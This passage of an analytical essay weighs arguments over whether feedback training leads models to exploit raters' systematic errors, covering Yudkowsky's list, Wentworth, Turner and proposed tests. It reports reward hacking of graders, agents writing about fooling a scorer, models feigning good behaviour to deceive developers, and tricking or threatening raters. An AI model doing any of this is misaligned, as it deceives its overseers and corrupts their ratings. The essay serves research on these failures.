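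Agent theory comes closer to explaining rater error. Gao and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann for the problems their experiment left out. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an irrational agent's choices can reveal about its preferences. A rater may pick a flattering answer because they value flattery or because they believed it, and the choice is the same in both cases. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably reveal which is true. This is a contribution from agent theory, but Everitt and colleagues use mirror worlds to make a similar point about policies with no goals, and Ziegler and colleagues found their raters' shortcut by reading the summaries.

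It is hard to discuss exploited graders without talking about beliefs and goals. METR explained the attack on Hugging Face in terms of what the agents thought the scorer would check. This explanation uses the idea of an agent informally. The mathematics of ideal agents would have fitted the case badly, because some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to help others.

Agent theory supplied a guarantee for best-of-n sampling after practitioners had already adopted the method. Informal arguments about AI risk have a better claim to have contributed remedies, since they motivated debate and recursive reward modelling, but nobody has yet shown that either technique produces models that mislead people less. Christiano contrasts his approach with attempts to specify human utility formally. He also thinks that much of the earlier alignment work addressed problems that feedback training already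 solves, and that this work would be needed only if feedback training required far too many ratings.

### Yudkowsky's argument about raters

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* opens with item 20, which concerns human feedback. Yudkowsky argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings must therefore predict these errors too, and will give high scores to answers that cause them. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned the function behind the ratings and perfectly maximised it would kill the raters.

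The first half of the argument is ordinary statistics, and experiments support it. For example, reward models have learned raters' preference for agreement. The conclusion is harder to assess, because no existing system maximises anything perfectly.

Zack Davis, a programmer and blogger, challenged this kind of argument in 2024 in a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist points out that a network can learn to read handwritten digits even if the data contain twenty random labels for every correct one. The random labels, spread evenly over ten digits, give each digit two votes, so the right digit leads by three to two. The optimist asks why biased ratings should be so much worse.

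The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that item 20 was the standard answer. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not errors that labelers share. If 12 of 21 people misread a certain kind of 7 as a 1, more labels will only make the network more confident that it is a 1.

This explains why a model would be wrong in some places, but it doesn't explain why the mistakes would be lethal. Eli Tyre put that objection to Wentworth in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Wentworth answered that a slightly inaccurate measure is harmless as long as it is slightly inaccurate everywhere. A short proof supports him. Suppose a proxy $P$ never differs from the true score $T$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $y_P$ be the answer with the highest proxy score and $y_T$ the truly best answer. Then

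$$T(y_P)\;\ge\;P(y_P)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;P(y_T)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;T(y_T)-2\varepsilon.$$

If the proxy is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, even perfect optimisation loses at most $2\varepsilon$, so a disaster requires a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere. On a ten-point scale, a maximum error of half a point limits the loss to one point.

Wentworth thinks human ratings are badly wrong in many places, even about people's own happiness. He says queues took up 95% of his time at a theme park but make up about 30% of his memory of the day. As a counterexample, Tyre described a measure he considered merely imprecise. When he was 20, he tried to read more pages a day and drifted towards lighter books. But by the inequality above, a measure that led him to a much worse choice must have been badly wrong about some books, so his example fits Wentworth's account.

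Tyre also suggested that a huge number of examples of happy situations might define the concept well enough to survive strong optimisation. Wentworth agreed that a model would probably form a recognisably human concept of happiness, even without labelled examples, and that a system pursuing it might turn out all right. But he doubted that training on ratings would make a system pursue it. He expected the system to pursue high ratings instead, and thought Yudkowsky would expect some stranger goal.

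Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the assumption that training installs reward as a goal. He was answering nearby items on Yudkowsky's list, but his objection also applies to item 20. On his account, a reward changes how a network computes but is not itself the network's goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that is not all the trainer wants. By the same reasoning, developers need a reward that teaches the right behaviour, even if it would not be safe to maximise. Turner accepts that nobody knows how to do this reliably for a superintelligent system.

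Davis's optimist similarly argues that reinforcement learning makes a model repeat the kind of behavior that earned rewards, rather than search for whatever would earn the most. She adds that language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, and that the KL penalty keeps them close to it. She cites Stiennon and colleagues' curve as evidence that a little drift helps but a lot hurts. She also asks why GPT-4 doesn't threaten or bribe its raters, since it can evidently think of doing so.

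Writing in the pessimist's voice, Wentworth replied that empty threats and promises don't work well. He recalled a Boy Scout exercise in which each person tried to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. Only two people succeeded. One handed over a dollar, and Wentworth made his partner think the exercise had ended. So he would expect models to exploit raters by tricking them.

His better argument is that Stiennon and colleagues' curve measures only raters' approval, so it couldn't reveal a trick that fooled them. Detecting one requires a more reliable standard than the ratings that trained the model. Later that year, Wen and colleagues used answers checked without a time limit as that standard, but the missing passages weaken their result.

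Turner is right to object to the word "perfectly" in item 20, but his objection doesn't show that imperfect training is safe. The o3 checkpoints increasingly did what the grader rewarded, which suggests that training can produce something close to the reward-seeking he doubts, though this evidence comes from one run without safety training. Davis's optimist can point out that the agents METR studied wrote about fooling an automated scorer but never about fooling people.

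### Does success so far count as evidence?

Most chatbots behave well most of the time, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. In his list, which MIRI also publishes, he says that problems that appear in highly intelligent systems may be absent from weaker ones, or may return after a first fix. One such problem is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. He guesses that about half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear only after that one does. On this view, good behaviour at present was always likely, so it is little evidence against him.

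Probability theory supports part of this reply. Suppose someone gives Yudkowsky's view a 50% chance of being right, and thinks a current model would pass some test 90% of the time if he is right and 95% if he is wrong. One pass would lower the 50% to 49%, while one failure would raise it to 67%. It is therefore reasonable to learn more from a rare failure than from a routine success. But successes add up, and twenty independent passes would lower the estimate to about 25%.

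Present success is evidence for one of the two views over the other unless it is exactly equally likely under both. If it is, then failure is also equally likely under both, and neither outcome is evidence. Anyone who dismisses well-behaved chatbots as evidence for this reason can't count sycophancy or the July attack as confirmation.

Yudkowsky also allows that researchers could deliberately produce some of the later problems in weaker systems and study them there. He doubts that they would anticipate all the dangerous problems, or that solutions found in weaker systems would still work in stronger ones.

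Christiano's position falls between the two camps. He expects simple versions of feedback training to have serious problems and perhaps be unworkable. But he thinks almost all the arguments that the approach can't work apply only to models more capable than humans, and that nobody knows how much more capable. He considers the existing arguments good enough to make it plausible that models would learn to feign good behaviour despite simple countermeasures, but not good enough to justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

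### What would prove each side wrong

Researchers could test the mechanism in item 20 by giving raters a known blind spot and training a series of increasingly capable models on their ratings. Careful judges without the blind spot would then measure the share of answers that were wrong but approved by the raters. If that share stayed flat or fell as the models became more capable and the optimisation harder, Yudkowsky and Wentworth would be wrong about how readily training exploits systematic errors. Only a far more capable system that had learned from flawed ratings and still behaved well could refute the claim that such training is lethal, and Yudkowsky argues that nobody should risk building one.

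The same experiment would show that Davis's optimist is wrong if models that stayed close to their starting policies increasingly exploited the blind spot, particularly with tricks that the starting policies almost never used.

Turner would be wrong if models trained by several methods regularly pursued the grader's approval where it conflicted with what their developers intended, and still did so after safety training. Højmark and colleagues taught models false facts about the grader, and their method could test this on models close to release.

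People who say that the present success of feedback training doesn't test the theory can be proved wrong only if they specify when success would count as a test. They might predict that once models can do a month of skilled work unaided, at least one in a hundred of their answers will deceive a careful rater. Anyone with such a model and a budget for raters could then check.
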